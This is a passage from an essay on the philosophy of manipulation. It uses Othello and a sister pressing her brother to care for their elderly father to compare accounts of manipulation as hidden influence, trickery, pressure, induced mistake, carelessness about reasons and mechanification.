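# Whether understanding how moral people think makes it possible to manipulate them

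## What does it mean to manipulate people through their moral motives?

To manipulate people is to get them to do something without giving them good reasons, forcing them or threatening them. Much manipulation exploits vanity, greed or fear, but some exploits motives that people usually admire in each other, such as guilt after doing wrong, a sense of duty, pity for someone in need, or a readiness to trust. Anyone who understands how these motives work seems to have a way to exploit them. Philosophers since Plato have argued about how much power this understanding gives, and more recent philosophers have argued about how its misuse differs from honest moral argument.

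The plot of Shakespeare's *Othello* depends on this kind of manipulation. Iago is an officer under Othello, a general in the service of Venice. Othello has made Michael Cassio his lieutenant, a post Iago wanted, and Iago sets out to ruin both men by making Othello believe that Cassio is sleeping with Othello's wife, Desdemona. She is innocent, so Iago has to fake the signs of guilt. He gets Cassio drunk on watch and has an accomplice, Roderigo, pick a fight with him, and Othello dismisses Cassio. Iago then advises Cassio to ask Desdemona to plead for him, intending to tell Othello that she pleads out of lust, so that the harder she tries to help, the guiltier she will look. Alone on stage, Iago says he will "out of her own goodness make the net / That shall enmesh them all".

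### What Iago has to know

Iago manipulates Cassio first through his courtesy and then through his shame. Cassio knows he gets drunk easily, but guests are waiting at the door, and he agrees to another cup against his own judgement. After the brawl, he is so ashamed that he would rather ask Othello to despise him than ask so good a commander to take back a drunkard. This is almost too much guilt for Iago's plan, because Cassio might never ask for his post back. So Iago tells him he is too severe a moralist before sending him to Desdemona for help. Iago has to know roughly how much guilt will make Cassio act and how much will stop him.

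Iago's plot relies on his knowing that Desdemona does more than people ask of her and does not give up. He tells Cassio that she thinks it a fault in herself to do only what she is asked. In the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Othello*, she promises Cassio that when she vows a friendship she performs it "to the last article", and she tells Othello that Cassio has left part of his grief with her. Iago then advises Othello to keep Cassio waiting and to notice whether she pleads for him insistently. If she had taken her promises more lightly, she would have dropped the matter and looked innocent. Instead, she is still pleading for Cassio when Othello, by now frantic with jealousy, demands to see the handkerchief he once gave her, which Iago has planted in Cassio's room.

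Othello is trusting and cares about justice. Iago hates him, but acknowledges in his speeches (Folger Digital Texts) that Othello is constant, loving and noble, with a "free and open nature" that takes men for honest if they seem so. Iago therefore lets Othello conclude for himself that Desdemona is unfaithful. He hints, breaks off, and protests that no duty obliges him to share his thoughts. Othello reasons that such pauses are a trick in a dishonest man but a sign of something real in a just one, and he is sure that Iago is just. His reasoning is mostly sound, but he is wrong about Iago. By the last act Othello thinks it is his duty to kill his wife, because otherwise she will betray more men, and afterwards he insists that he acted out of honour, not hate.

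Moral motives are only part of what Iago uses. Othello also fears that his colour and his age have cost him his wife's love, and Iago tells him lies, including an invented account of Cassio talking in his sleep. Iago leads Roderigo along mainly with the hope of getting Desdemona into bed. He also misjudges his wife, Emilia, who had picked up the handkerchief and given it to him to please him. When she finds Desdemona dead, she says that it is proper to obey her husband, "but not now", and tells everyone how he got it. He kills her for it, too late to save himself. This is fiction, and the characters respond to Iago as their author needed them to. The play shows how such a scheme could work, but it isn't evidence of how often one succeeds.

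### The terms

Here, a *moral motive* is a disposition to act because something seems right, owed, fair or needed. Guilt and compassion both count. Othello's motive for killing Desdemona is moral in this sense because the killing seems just to him, even though it is monstrous.

A *conscientious person* is someone strongly moved by what they believe is right. Psychologists use "conscientiousness" for a broad personality trait, measured by questionnaires that mostly pick up order and diligence. A person can have either quality without the other. Iago is patient, thorough and anxious not to let delay weaken his plan, so he might do rather well on such a questionnaire. A disorganised person who misses every deadline but cannot walk past someone in trouble would do badly on it, despite being conscientious in the sense that matters for moral manipulation. We can therefore learn little from findings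 about the trait alone about how people with strong consciences fare.

In *Manipulation*, the philosopher Patrick Todd (2013) illustrates rational persuasion and coercion with two people who want Valerie's money. Rick, a charity worker, asks her for a donation and points out what he takes to be the moral reasons for helping people in need. This is *rational persuasion*, which works by offering what the speaker takes to be good reasons, even if the speaker is mistaken about them. Cody tells her to hand over her money or lose her life. This is *coercion*, which gets someone to act by force or by a threat that they cannot reasonably resist. Neither Rick nor Cody is manipulating Valerie. Since Rick appeals directly to her moral motives, his case shows that such an appeal is not manipulative in itself.

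*Manipulation* is influence that is neither of these and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with ten tactics that Irving might try after failing to persuade Tonya with reasons. These include making her feel guilty about what she prefers, nagging her, threatening to sulk, heightening one of her fears, and making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. The first is a *guilt appeal*, an attempt to influence someone by making them feel guilty, whether or not they deserve to. The entry adds that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation if what she prefers is seriously immoral.

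A simpler definition of manipulation would cover all influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. But if manipulation is also always wrong, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence left, and few people would accept that. Todd's example is a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes to attract his date without using arguments, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong.

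A person has *autonomy* when they govern their choices by their own values and reasoning. Todd says the standard worry about manipulation is that it violates or undermines autonomy. That worry is harder to state when manipulation works through moral motives. Desdemona pleads for Cassio because she is kind and keeps her word. Iago did not implant these motives, and she would endorse them. She is governing herself in the sense that she acts on her own values. But Iago controls what she knows, and through that he controls what her kindness will bring about. Whether this takes away her autonomy, or leaves it intact and wrongs her in some other way, depends on how much an autonomous person has to understand about what they are doing.

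Finally, the word "empathy" covers two abilities. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what another person thinks or feels, and *affective empathy* is sharing that feeling or being moved by it. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Desdemona shows affective empathy when she shares some of Cassio's grief. Iago knows about the grief as well as she does but isn't moved by it. Psychologists would have to find out whether real manipulators are like him in this way.

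### Three questions

The worry that understanding moral people makes it possible to manipulate them runs together at least three questions:

1. Is knowledge of people's moral motives necessary for manipulating them through those motives, is it sufficient, or does it merely help?
2. What makes a particular use of that knowledge manipulative?
3. Is having such knowledge, and using it, compatible with respect for the people concerned?

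Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if every manipulator needed to understand how moral people think, a good friend or a good teacher might need to understand it just as much, and we would still not know whether either of them was doing anything wrong.

### Knowledge, motive, opportunity and skill

The oldest of these problems is how much the knowledge contributes. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates dismisses the rhetoric of his day as a knack for flattery. In the more constructive *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1914), he asks what a speaker would have to know to have a real art. He compares a speaker without this knowledge to a man whom nobody would call a physician, because he knows which drugs warm the body, cool it or make it vomit, but not whom to give them to, when, or how much. Since a speaker works on the soul,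 he must know what kinds of soul and speech there are, and why a given kind of speech moves one sort of person but not another.

For Plato, knowledge of souls is necessary for the art but not sufficient. When the student meets a man, he has to recognise which of the natures he was taught about the man has, and he has to know when to speak and when to keep quiet. He also needs natural talent and practice, and a speaker who lacks any of these will be incomplete. Plato also admits that wise men are not the only ones who can benefit. Socrates imagines telling Tisias, a teacher who cared about what sounds probable rather than what is true, that a wise man would take on so much labour only to please the gods. He then grants that the same labour would best serve Tisias's own ends.

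In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a speech can persuade through the character the speaker conveys, the emotions it stirs in the hearers, and its arguments. To command all three, a speaker must be able to reason, understand "human character and goodness in their various forms", and know what causes each emotion and how to excite it. A persuader therefore needs to understand goodness, whatever he means to do with that understanding. Aristotle also observes that we believe good men more readily than others, especially where certainty is impossible. Iago benefits from this, since nearly everyone in *Othello* calls him honest. However, Aristotle wanted the speech itself to create such trust, while Iago draws on a reputation he built beforehand.

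For Aristotle, rhetoric studies what convinces people of a given type, because no art deals with individuals, just as medicine doesn't study what will cure Socrates in particular. Iago needs the more specific knowledge of what Othello and Desdemona will do. His skill is closer to the ability to recognise individuals that Plato asked for, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn that from a book.

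Understanding how moral people think doesn't make someone want to harm them. Aristotle remarked that a man is a sophist because of his moral purpose, not his ability, and the same is true of a manipulator. Desdemona knows very well that Othello can refuse her nothing, but she never thinks of using this against him. Iago resents being passed over for promotion and suspects, though he admits he may be wrong, that Othello has slept with his wife, Emilia. He also has opportunity, some of it by luck, as he gets the handkerchief only because Desdemona drops it while trying to bind Othello's aching head. Finally, he is skilled at pausing in ways that make Othello suspicious, which someone else who knew Othello just as well might do badly.

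Todd comes close to saying that a manipulator needs this knowledge. He adapts a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road earns a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. The man tells drivers bound for Pinsk that an accident has closed their road. Todd thinks the drivers will feel duped when they find out, but probably not manipulated. He suspects this is because the trick relies on no special knowledge of their situation or psychology, only on the general fact that people believe what others tell them.

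That seems too strong, because it would make special knowledge part of the idea of manipulation. Nagging, one of Irving's tactics, requires almost no insight into the person nagged. A beggar with a false bandage needs to know only that passers-by pity the injured, and many people would call what he does manipulative. More plausibly, crude moral manipulation needs only common knowledge about people, and detailed knowledge of an individual starts to matter when a plan depends, like Iago's, on what several people will do one after another.

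### Use and respect

Manipulative uses of this knowledge are hard to identify by technique alone, as *Othello* illustrates. Iago advises Cassio to ask Desdemona for help. The advice is freely given, plausible and good, since Desdemona really is the person most likely to win Othello round. In a soliloquy, Iago asks how he can be a villain when he counsels Cassio "directly to his good". Desdemona, meanwhile, promises Cassio in the Folger Shakespeare Library text that she will give her husband no rest, keep him awake and talk him out of patience. Judged by technique alone, Iago would be the honest adviser and Desdemona the manipulator. The difference between them must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what Iago hides or in what he wants for the people he advises, and competing definitions of manipulation disagree on this point.

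Plato has Gorgias argue that nobody should blame a boxing teacher whose pupil goes home and beats his father, and that teachers of rhetoric are likewise not to blame when their pupils misuse it. This argument that a skill is neutral has some force for knowledge of moral motives too, because comforting someone who feels guilty takes much the same understanding as exploiting them. Othello admires Iago because Iago "knows all qualities with a learnèd spirit / Of human dealings", and Othello is right that this is good to find in a friend.

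Using the knowledge is harder to defend in general terms. Todd thinks manipulation is plausibly at least prima facie wrong, meaning that a person who attempts it needs an excuse or a justification. Some Kantians would go further and say that manipulation treats a person merely as a means and that nothing can excuse it. Neither view implies that having the knowledge is wrong. But the comparison with boxing is incomplete, because few people would mind learning that a friend could box, while many would mind learning that the friend had worked out exactly what makes them feel guilty, even if he had never used it.

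## When does a moral appeal become manipulation rather than persuasion?

A woman wants her brother to look after their father, who is eighty-two, lives alone and has fallen twice since the autumn. The brother lives nearby, has a job and two small children, and visits every Sunday. He thinks that a paid carer in the evenings would be the best arrangement. His sister knows that he hates to think of himself as a bad son. She could try to change his mind in five ways:

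- *Plain statement.* She tells him truthfully that their father has fallen twice and needs company in the evenings.
- *Vivid description.* She tells him, also truthfully, that after the second fall their father lay on the bathroom floor for three hours in the dark, calling for their dead mother.
- *Exaggeration.* She says the doctor insists that somebody must be there every night, when the doctor only recommended help with the stairs.
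- *Undeserved accusation.* She calls him selfish, though she knows that he isn't.
- *Nagging.* She rings every evening and asks again, adding nothing new, until he gives in.

All five work through his moral motives, even the nagging, since a man who felt he owed his family nothing would stop answering the phone. But most people would probably call the plain statement persuasion and the exaggeration manipulation, and hesitate over the nagging. Philosophers have proposed several definitions to explain judgements like these, and whether the sister is manipulating him depends on which definition is used.

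### Why an emotional appeal need not be manipulative

The sister may be able to work on her brother's feelings, rather than give him reasons, without manipulating him. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a draft of a chapter she published in 2014, Barnhill attributes to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp the view that one person psychologically manipulates another by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding. She objects that this would cover asking someone on a date in a cute, flirtatious way, which needn't be manipulative.

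The view also has trouble with ordinary moral argument. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative, even when they rely more on feelings than on facts. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives an example much like the sister's vivid description. A speaker describes in detail the plight of starving children in Rwanda to make a listener sad enough to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and denies that it is manipulation.

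His reason comes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions determine what people pay attention to. Fear makes us notice an approaching tornado. The brother already knew that his father had fallen, but he may not have thought about what the fall was like for him, and pity makes him think about it. Pity helps him reason well because what the fall was like is relevant to whether a visit every Sunday is enough. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, finds that argument and other kinds of influence are often "two sides of the same coin", so we are unlikely to identify manipulation just by looking for influence that isn't argument.

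A vivid and true description can still mislead. The sister misleads her brother if she lets him think the night on the bathroom floor was typical when it was the one bad night in a good year. She might also try to make him more distressed than she thinks the facts warrant. In both cases she is at fault for what she is trying to make him believe or feel, and she could do the same with dry statistics.

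The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter rule for democratic persuasion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises it, persuaders shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share. This seems right about a sister who fakes a sob. But a nurse who stopped feeling pity years ago could describe the same night accurately, hoping to move the brother, and it would be strange to call her a manipulator because she no longer feels it herself.

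### Hidden influence

Another common view is that manipulators work in secret. The best-known version, which Klenk (2021) discusses in *(Online) manipulation*, comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), who write that "manipulation is hidden influence". They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. On this view, if the target sees what is going on, the influencer has only tried to manipulate them.

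By this definition, the plain statement and the vivid description are not manipulative, because the brother can see what his sister is doing. The exaggeration is manipulative if he trusts her and cannot easily check what she says. If he could expose it with one call to the surgery, it is less clear that her influence is hidden. This is awkward for the definition, because her conduct seems no better when it is easy to detect.

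The main counterexamples are guilt trips and nagging done openly, like the sister's nightly calls. Barnhill points out that people often know someone is manipulating them into guilt, pity or embarrassment, but still feel it and act on it. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, gives a similar case about jealousy. Megan flirts with a shop assistant in front of her boyfriend, Darcy. He knows she is only trying to make him jealous, but he feels jealous anyway.

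According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would class open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Neither seems to fit the case of a sister who nags her brother. She is no longer offering him reasons, good or bad, and he could refuse her without serious consequences.

Klenk also rejects the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but he explains why it attracts people. If the sister influences her brother openly and he goes along willingly, it is hard to say what she did wrong. If he goes along unwillingly, she seems to have coerced him. Neither case leaves room for manipulation, so people conclude that manipulation must be hidden. But the nagging example suggests a third possibility, in which the brother agrees freely, could easily refuse, and still thinks as he says yes that he is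 making the wrong choice.

*The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (Radim Belohrad, 2019) defends a modified version of this view, in which deception about the manipulator's intentions is essential to manipulation. This explains why the undeserved accusation is manipulative, since the sister pretends to give her honest opinion of her brother while trying to get him to take on the evenings. But nagging can be manipulative even when the intention is obvious, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it is when a teenager nags for a new phone.

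### Leading someone astray

Noggle starts instead from the idea that a manipulator leads the victim astray. The manipulator has three "levers", belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideals that people try to live up to. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make things stand out only as much as they matter. For Noggle, someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall further short of these ideals. Philosophers call this kind of view a *trickery* account.

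By this standard the exaggeration is clearly manipulation, because the sister wants her brother to believe something false. She is lying about the doctor, and Noggle treats lying as a form of manipulation. Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but makes an exception for lies, which she admits is ad hoc. In her view, the sister would be manipulating her brother if she misled him through hints or a careful choice of facts, but not if she simply lied to him.

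The trickery account also doesn't cover cases where people don't know whether they are misleading anyone. Suppose the sister tells her brother that the doctor is worried sick, without knowing or caring whether this is true. She isn't trying to give him a false belief, because for all she knows it is true. Dunstan would extend the account to such cases by borrowing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

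### Deserved and undeserved guilt

The trickery account works best for the accusation of selfishness. Barnhill illustrates the point with two cases about Janice and her father, Mike. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and Mike wants her to save her money. Instead of saying so, he spends a weekend telling her that Brazil is dangerous and that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels very guilty and cancels the trip. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends a weekend telling her that she did wrong and should return the money. She feels very guilty and returns it.

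In both cases, Mike repeats himself all weekend and appeals to Janice's guilt. Barnhill thinks he manipulates her only in the holiday case, because there he makes her feel guilt that he himself considers excessive. In the embezzlement case, he makes her feel the guilt he thinks she ought to feel. Whether a guilt appeal is manipulative therefore depends on whether the guilt is warranted, or at least on whether the person making the appeal thinks it is.

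The sister knows that her brother isn't selfish, so her accusation resembles Mike's complaints about Brazil. The verdict would be different if her brother had promised to take two evenings a week and then hadn't visited since the summer. She could then call him selfish and mean it. Her words might be harsher than necessary, but she would be trying to get him to see something true about himself.

An appeal to deserved guilt can still be manipulative. If the brother has missed one visit, he may deserve to feel a little guilty, but his sister would be manipulating him if she tried to make him feel that he had abandoned his father. He may also deserve to feel guilty about something unrelated. Noggle describes Jack, who is arguing with his partner, Jill, about whose family to spend the holidays with. Jack reminds her that she may lose her job, to make her too anxious to hold out. Her anxiety is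 reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Similarly, the sister might bring up a loan that her brother never repaid. He should feel bad about the loan, but it has no bearing on who should sit with their father.

Barnhill adds a self-interest condition to her definition of manipulation, which has an odd consequence for moral motives. In her final definition, a manipulator intentionally and directly influences someone so that they fall short of the manipulator's ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that typically aren't in that person's self-interest, or probably won't be this time. She adds the condition because of an imaginary case in which the adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking policies will get him re-elected. Rove encourages what he himself regards as too much self-interest, yet Barnhill thinks he is only giving advice.

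Suppose the sister truthfully tells her brother that their father may leave the house to whoever looks after him, hoping to make him greedier than she thinks decent. On this definition she probably isn't manipulating him. She would be if she made him feel too guilty, because excessive guilt is usually bad for the person who feels it. Barnhill lists tender-heartedness among the perceived weaknesses that guilt trips exploit. This may well be how people use the word, but it means that appeals to conscience count as manipulation more easily than appeals to greed, and it is hard to see why appeals to greed should be exempt.

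### Nagging and pressure

Nagging is harder for the trickery account to explain. The sister tells her brother nothing false, and if her calls annoy him, his annoyance may be fully warranted. For this reason, Noggle's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as a serious challenge to the account.

Noggle's 1996 paper offers some material for an answer. In one example, Hansel sulks so that Gretel will let him choose the restaurant when it is her turn. She already knows what he wants, so he isn't changing her beliefs, but he is trying to get her to give his preference more weight than it deserves. Noggle also treats temptation as manipulation, because a tempter tries to make people most want to do something they don't think they have most reason to do. If the sister is trying to make her brother want peace so badly that he abandons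 a decision he still thinks right, she is doing something similar.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes an early statement of this view from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), in which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course. He could refuse, though it would be awkward, and he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. On this view nagging is a central case of manipulation, and the accusation of selfishness is manipulative because the brother can escape his sister's contempt only by agreeing.

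The view doesn't account for the exaggeration, which deceives the brother without making him worse off if he refuses. Most of its supporters don't mind, because they claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. Pressure that isn't manipulative is a more serious problem for them. In one of Barnhill's cases, two shoppers seize the same ten-dollar coat, and one glares at the other and says "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't expect him to do anything, but is intimidated and lets go. Barnhill thinks the first shopper intimidated the second without manipulating him.

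The truth can also exert pressure. Learning that his father lay on the floor for three hours might weigh more heavily on the brother than a month of phone calls. An account based on pressure therefore needs to separate the force of the facts from any force the sister adds. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also quotes, do this by looking at the influencer's aim. In their view, influence becomes manipulative when someone is no longer mainly trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead uses pressure to engineer agreement. This explains why it matters that the sister's calls add nothing new. If she rang every evening with a new and relevant argument, she would be a nuisance, but it isn't clear that she would be manipulating him.

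In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle tries to explain what nagging has in common with deception. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts *akratically*, going against their own judgement about what is best from weakness of will. Acting akratically is a mistake, as is having a false belief or an unfitting emotion, so manipulation in general is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle's 2025 book holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either in what people think and feel or in what they choose.

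Whether the nagging is manipulative now depends on what the brother thinks. If he still thinks that a paid carer would be best, and says yes because he can't face another call, he acts against his own judgment and his sister has manipulated him. If he had thought all along that he ought to help and was merely lazy, her calls got him to act on his own view, and he made no mistake. That seems right, since people sometimes ask their friends to nag them into doing what they already think they should.

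The hard case for Noggle is a brother who calmly decides to look after his father so that his sister will stop phoning in the evenings and they will get on better. He acts on his judgement, so he isn't weak-willed, but many people would still say that she manipulated him. Noggle could reply that she has only made refusing worse for him, as a hard bargainer might, and that this may be wrong for some other reason. The reply is consistent, but it implies that she manipulated a brother who gave in through weakness of will and not one who calmly agreed, even if both received exactly the same phone calls. In his own encyclopedia entry, Noggle writes that it remains to be seen whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing.

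### Not caring about reasons

The accounts so far focus on what the sister does, or tries to do, to her brother. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses on how she chooses her methods. He argues that manipulators ultimately choose a means of influence because it will get people to believe, feel or want something, not because it reveals reasons to them. They need not intend to mislead or harm anyone. Klenk compares manipulation to Frankfurt's bullshit rather than to lying, because the manipulator's fault is a lack of care about revealing reasons.

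On this view, the exaggeration and the accusation are manipulative, and so is the nagging if the sister keeps ringing only because it works. Even the plain statement can be manipulative. If she tells her brother the truth only because it is effective, and would have said anything else that worked as well, she is being careless about his reasons. This may seem too severe on someone who has told the truth, but it explains what is wrong with Iago's good advice to Cassio, which he gives without caring whether Cassio benefits. Klenk makes the same point about Othello. Iago plans every step, but he is negligent about Othello's reasons, which matter to him only as a way of making Othello act.

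Todd's man with the cologne is an obvious counterexample to Klenk's account, because he chooses the scent for its effect and not because it reveals any reason to like him. Klenk could answer that people are negligent only when they neglect a norm. He describes manipulation as violating norms about revealing reasons to other people, and perhaps no such norm applies to how people smell, though one surely applies when a sister tells her brother what he owes their father. But this answer makes the account depend on knowing when people owe each other reasons, which is close to what a definition of manipulation should explain.

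Most persuaders have mixed motives. The sister may search her memory for the true details that will move her brother most, as any good advocate would. A fair test is whether she would drop her most effective detail if she learned it was misleading. If she would, she cares about his reasons, however much she also wants to win.

### Treating a person like a machine

Given these disagreements, some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a definition. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that the concept is "combinatorially vague". In her view, deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses are all related to manipulation, but none is necessary or sufficient, and nobody can say exactly which combinations are enough. Barnhill is tempted by this view but, for now, keeps her own definition.

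Her joke reflects a real weakness in the view, since the defender of any failed definition could appeal to vagueness. Cohen gives the view more content. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he says that the essence of manipulation is "mechanification", or treating others as if they were machines. He means this as a metaphor that is part of the concept, not as a yes-or-no test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the features that he thinks make the metaphor apt. The influencer intends to influence the person in this mechanical way, gets into their head, and exploits their psychological vulnerabilities. The influence isn't transparent, has effects the person doesn't want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees.

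By these criteria, the undeserved accusation is strongly manipulative, because the sister has worked out that her brother is afraid of being a bad son and uses this fear to control him. The exaggeration scores high on lack of transparency. The nagging is less typical of manipulation because it is open and takes no insight, though she does treat him somewhat like an object that will give way if she keeps pushing. The vivid description has a trace of manipulation if she chose it with his particular fears in mind, and the plain statement has almost none.

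The main objection is that this account is too broad and leaves too many cases unsettled. Cohen counts it as manipulation to use non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. A sister who wanted to know whether she was manipulating her brother would learn only that she was doing it to some degree. In Cohen's defence, many useful concepts have no exact boundaries. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell's example of mountains, which geologists study and alpinists climb even though nobody can say exactly what counts as one. But they also note that if the cases have no feature in common, there can't be a single moral reason against all of them.

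### The sincere zealot

On trickery accounts, an appeal is manipulative only if it involves excessive guilt or a false belief, and people disagree about which guilt is excessive and which beliefs are false. Suppose the sister belongs to a strict religious community and believes that a son is wicked if he keeps any evening for himself while his father is alive. She calls her brother selfish and means it, and he is crushed.

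Noggle considers judging the guilt by an objective standard, the target's standard, or the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. He doubts that there is an objective standard for how much anger or shame a situation calls for. He also wants manipulation, like lying, to depend on what the person believes, since people who say what they believe to be false are lying even if it turns out to be true. This seems right about the exaggeration. The sister would still have tried to deceive her brother even if, without her knowing, the doctor had decided that their father needed someone every night. Finally, Noggle thinks a rule against manipulation would be little use if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it.

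It follows that the zealot isn't a manipulator. Noggle accepts this kind of result. He says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively, though what he does may be worse than what a "pretend" racist does, who is acting manipulatively. Werner finds this harder to accept and invents cases to show why. In one, a racist school principal talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly, because he honestly believes that fear and obedience are the ideal state for her. In another, a narcissist called Egon is convinced that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal whenever they serve him. By Noggle's standard, Egon can never manipulate anyone for his own benefit, however much he lies and plays on people's emotions.

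Werner traces the trouble to an ambiguity in Noggle's account. A belief about what is ideal for the brother presumably requires some attempt to see things from the brother's position, but Noggle doesn't say how much. Werner argues that Noggle can't fix this satisfactorily without considering whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person are valid.

The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which Egon, the principal and the zealot would all count as manipulators. Taken by itself, though, this standard would also count anyone who passed on an honest mistake. It would also turn many moral disagreements into accusations of manipulation. Whether the brother's guilt is excessive depends on what children owe their parents, and his sister could say just as sincerely that his friends are manipulating him when they tell him to relax.

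Klenk separates manipulative behaviour from the state of being manipulated, and a similar distinction helps here. The influencer's standard is suited to judging whether the sister is honest, and an objective standard to judging whether her brother has gone wrong. The zealous sister is honest, but her brother now feels guilt that he doesn't deserve. Calling her a manipulator would hide the difference between her and a sister who knew better, but her honesty doesn't make what happened to him harmless. Egon is different because he never asks what would be good for other people, so it is doubtful that he has the beliefs about their ideal state that Noggle's standard relies on. Klenk's own account would also classify zealots as manipulative if they have stopped caring whether what they say gives their listeners any reason to agree.

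### Manipulating without meaning to

If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, nobody can do it by accident. Marcia Baron illustrates the appeal of this view with an example that Jongepier and Klenk quote. Someone apologises for manipulating a friend, but says they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it. This sounds odd, while apologising for accidentally stepping on the friend's foot doesn't.

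Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a general requirement for manipulation from a specific one. The general requirement is that manipulators can form intentions and act on them. The specific one is that they have an intention with a certain content, such as the intention to make someone violate a norm, which Noggle requires. Baron requires less than Noggle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that manipulators need only aim to get others to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it, and that they needn't be aware of this aim.

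Kate Manne goes further in a 2014 example. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and that is plausibly why she gives them, though she doesn't consciously intend it. Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them, and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. The sister could be like Joan. She might end every call by saying how tired she is and that nobody should worry about her, and be sincerely hurt if her brother accused her of trying to make him feel guilty.

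If manipulation required a conscious plan, we could deny that Joan is a manipulator, but we would also have to excuse people because they hadn't examined themselves, along with most children, who can be very good at manipulation. Joan wants something from her relatives, even if she won't admit it to herself, and her presents are suited to getting it. Her case is good evidence that people can manipulate others without knowing it, but weaker evidence that they can do so without any aim.

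An algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever holds users' attention may select material that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. This case isolates the question of whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several possible responses, including dropping the requirement of intent, denying that this is manipulation, and tracing the manipulation to designers who took too little care.

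### The verdicts compared

The table applies each account to the original case, in which the sister knows that the doctor didn't insist and that her brother isn't selfish.

| Account | Plain statement | Vivid description | Exaggeration | Undeserved accusation | Nagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes, unless he could easily see through it | Only if he can't tell that she doesn't mean it | No |
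| Trickery | No | No, if she thinks his pity fits the facts | Yes, though Barnhill excludes plain lies | Yes | Disputed |
| Pressure | No | No | No verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistake | No | No, unless it misleads him | Yes | Yes, if he believes it or yields against his judgement | Yes, if he yields against his judgement |
| Carelessness about reasons | No, if she chose it to inform him | No, if she chose it to inform him | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she does it only because it works |
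| Treating him like a machine | Hardly at all | Slightly | Strongly | Strongly | To some extent |

On every account, the sister may move her brother by telling him the truth in good faith. Nearly all of them also rule out making him feel guilty for a fault she knows he doesn't have. The exception is the hidden-influence account, which doesn't rule this out when he sees what she is doing, and that is a good reason to doubt it. The accounts disagree most about nagging, perhaps because it is the tactic least like either argument or deceit.

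None of these definitions requires the manipulator to have special knowledge of the brother's conscience. Cohen comes closest, because his list includes getting into someone's head and exploiting their vulnerabilities, but he doesn't think either is necessary.

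## How are well-meaning people led to believe in duties they do not have?

If the brother believes his sister when she says that the doctor wants somebody in the house every night, he will probably conclude that he has to sleep at his father's. He has no such duty, because she has exaggerated what the doctor said. She has misled him without changing his values, since he already believed, rightly, that sons should look after fathers who aren't safe alone.

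### A moral decision as a chain

We can set out his decision as a chain with five links:

1. *A principle.* Children should look after a parent who isn't safe alone.
2. *The facts.* His father isn't safe alone at night.
3. *A view of himself.* He can take on the nights without neglecting his children or making himself ill.
4. *Attention.* His father's nights fill his mind when he decides, and paid carers don't occur to him.
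5. *A conclusion.* He must sleep at his father's every night.

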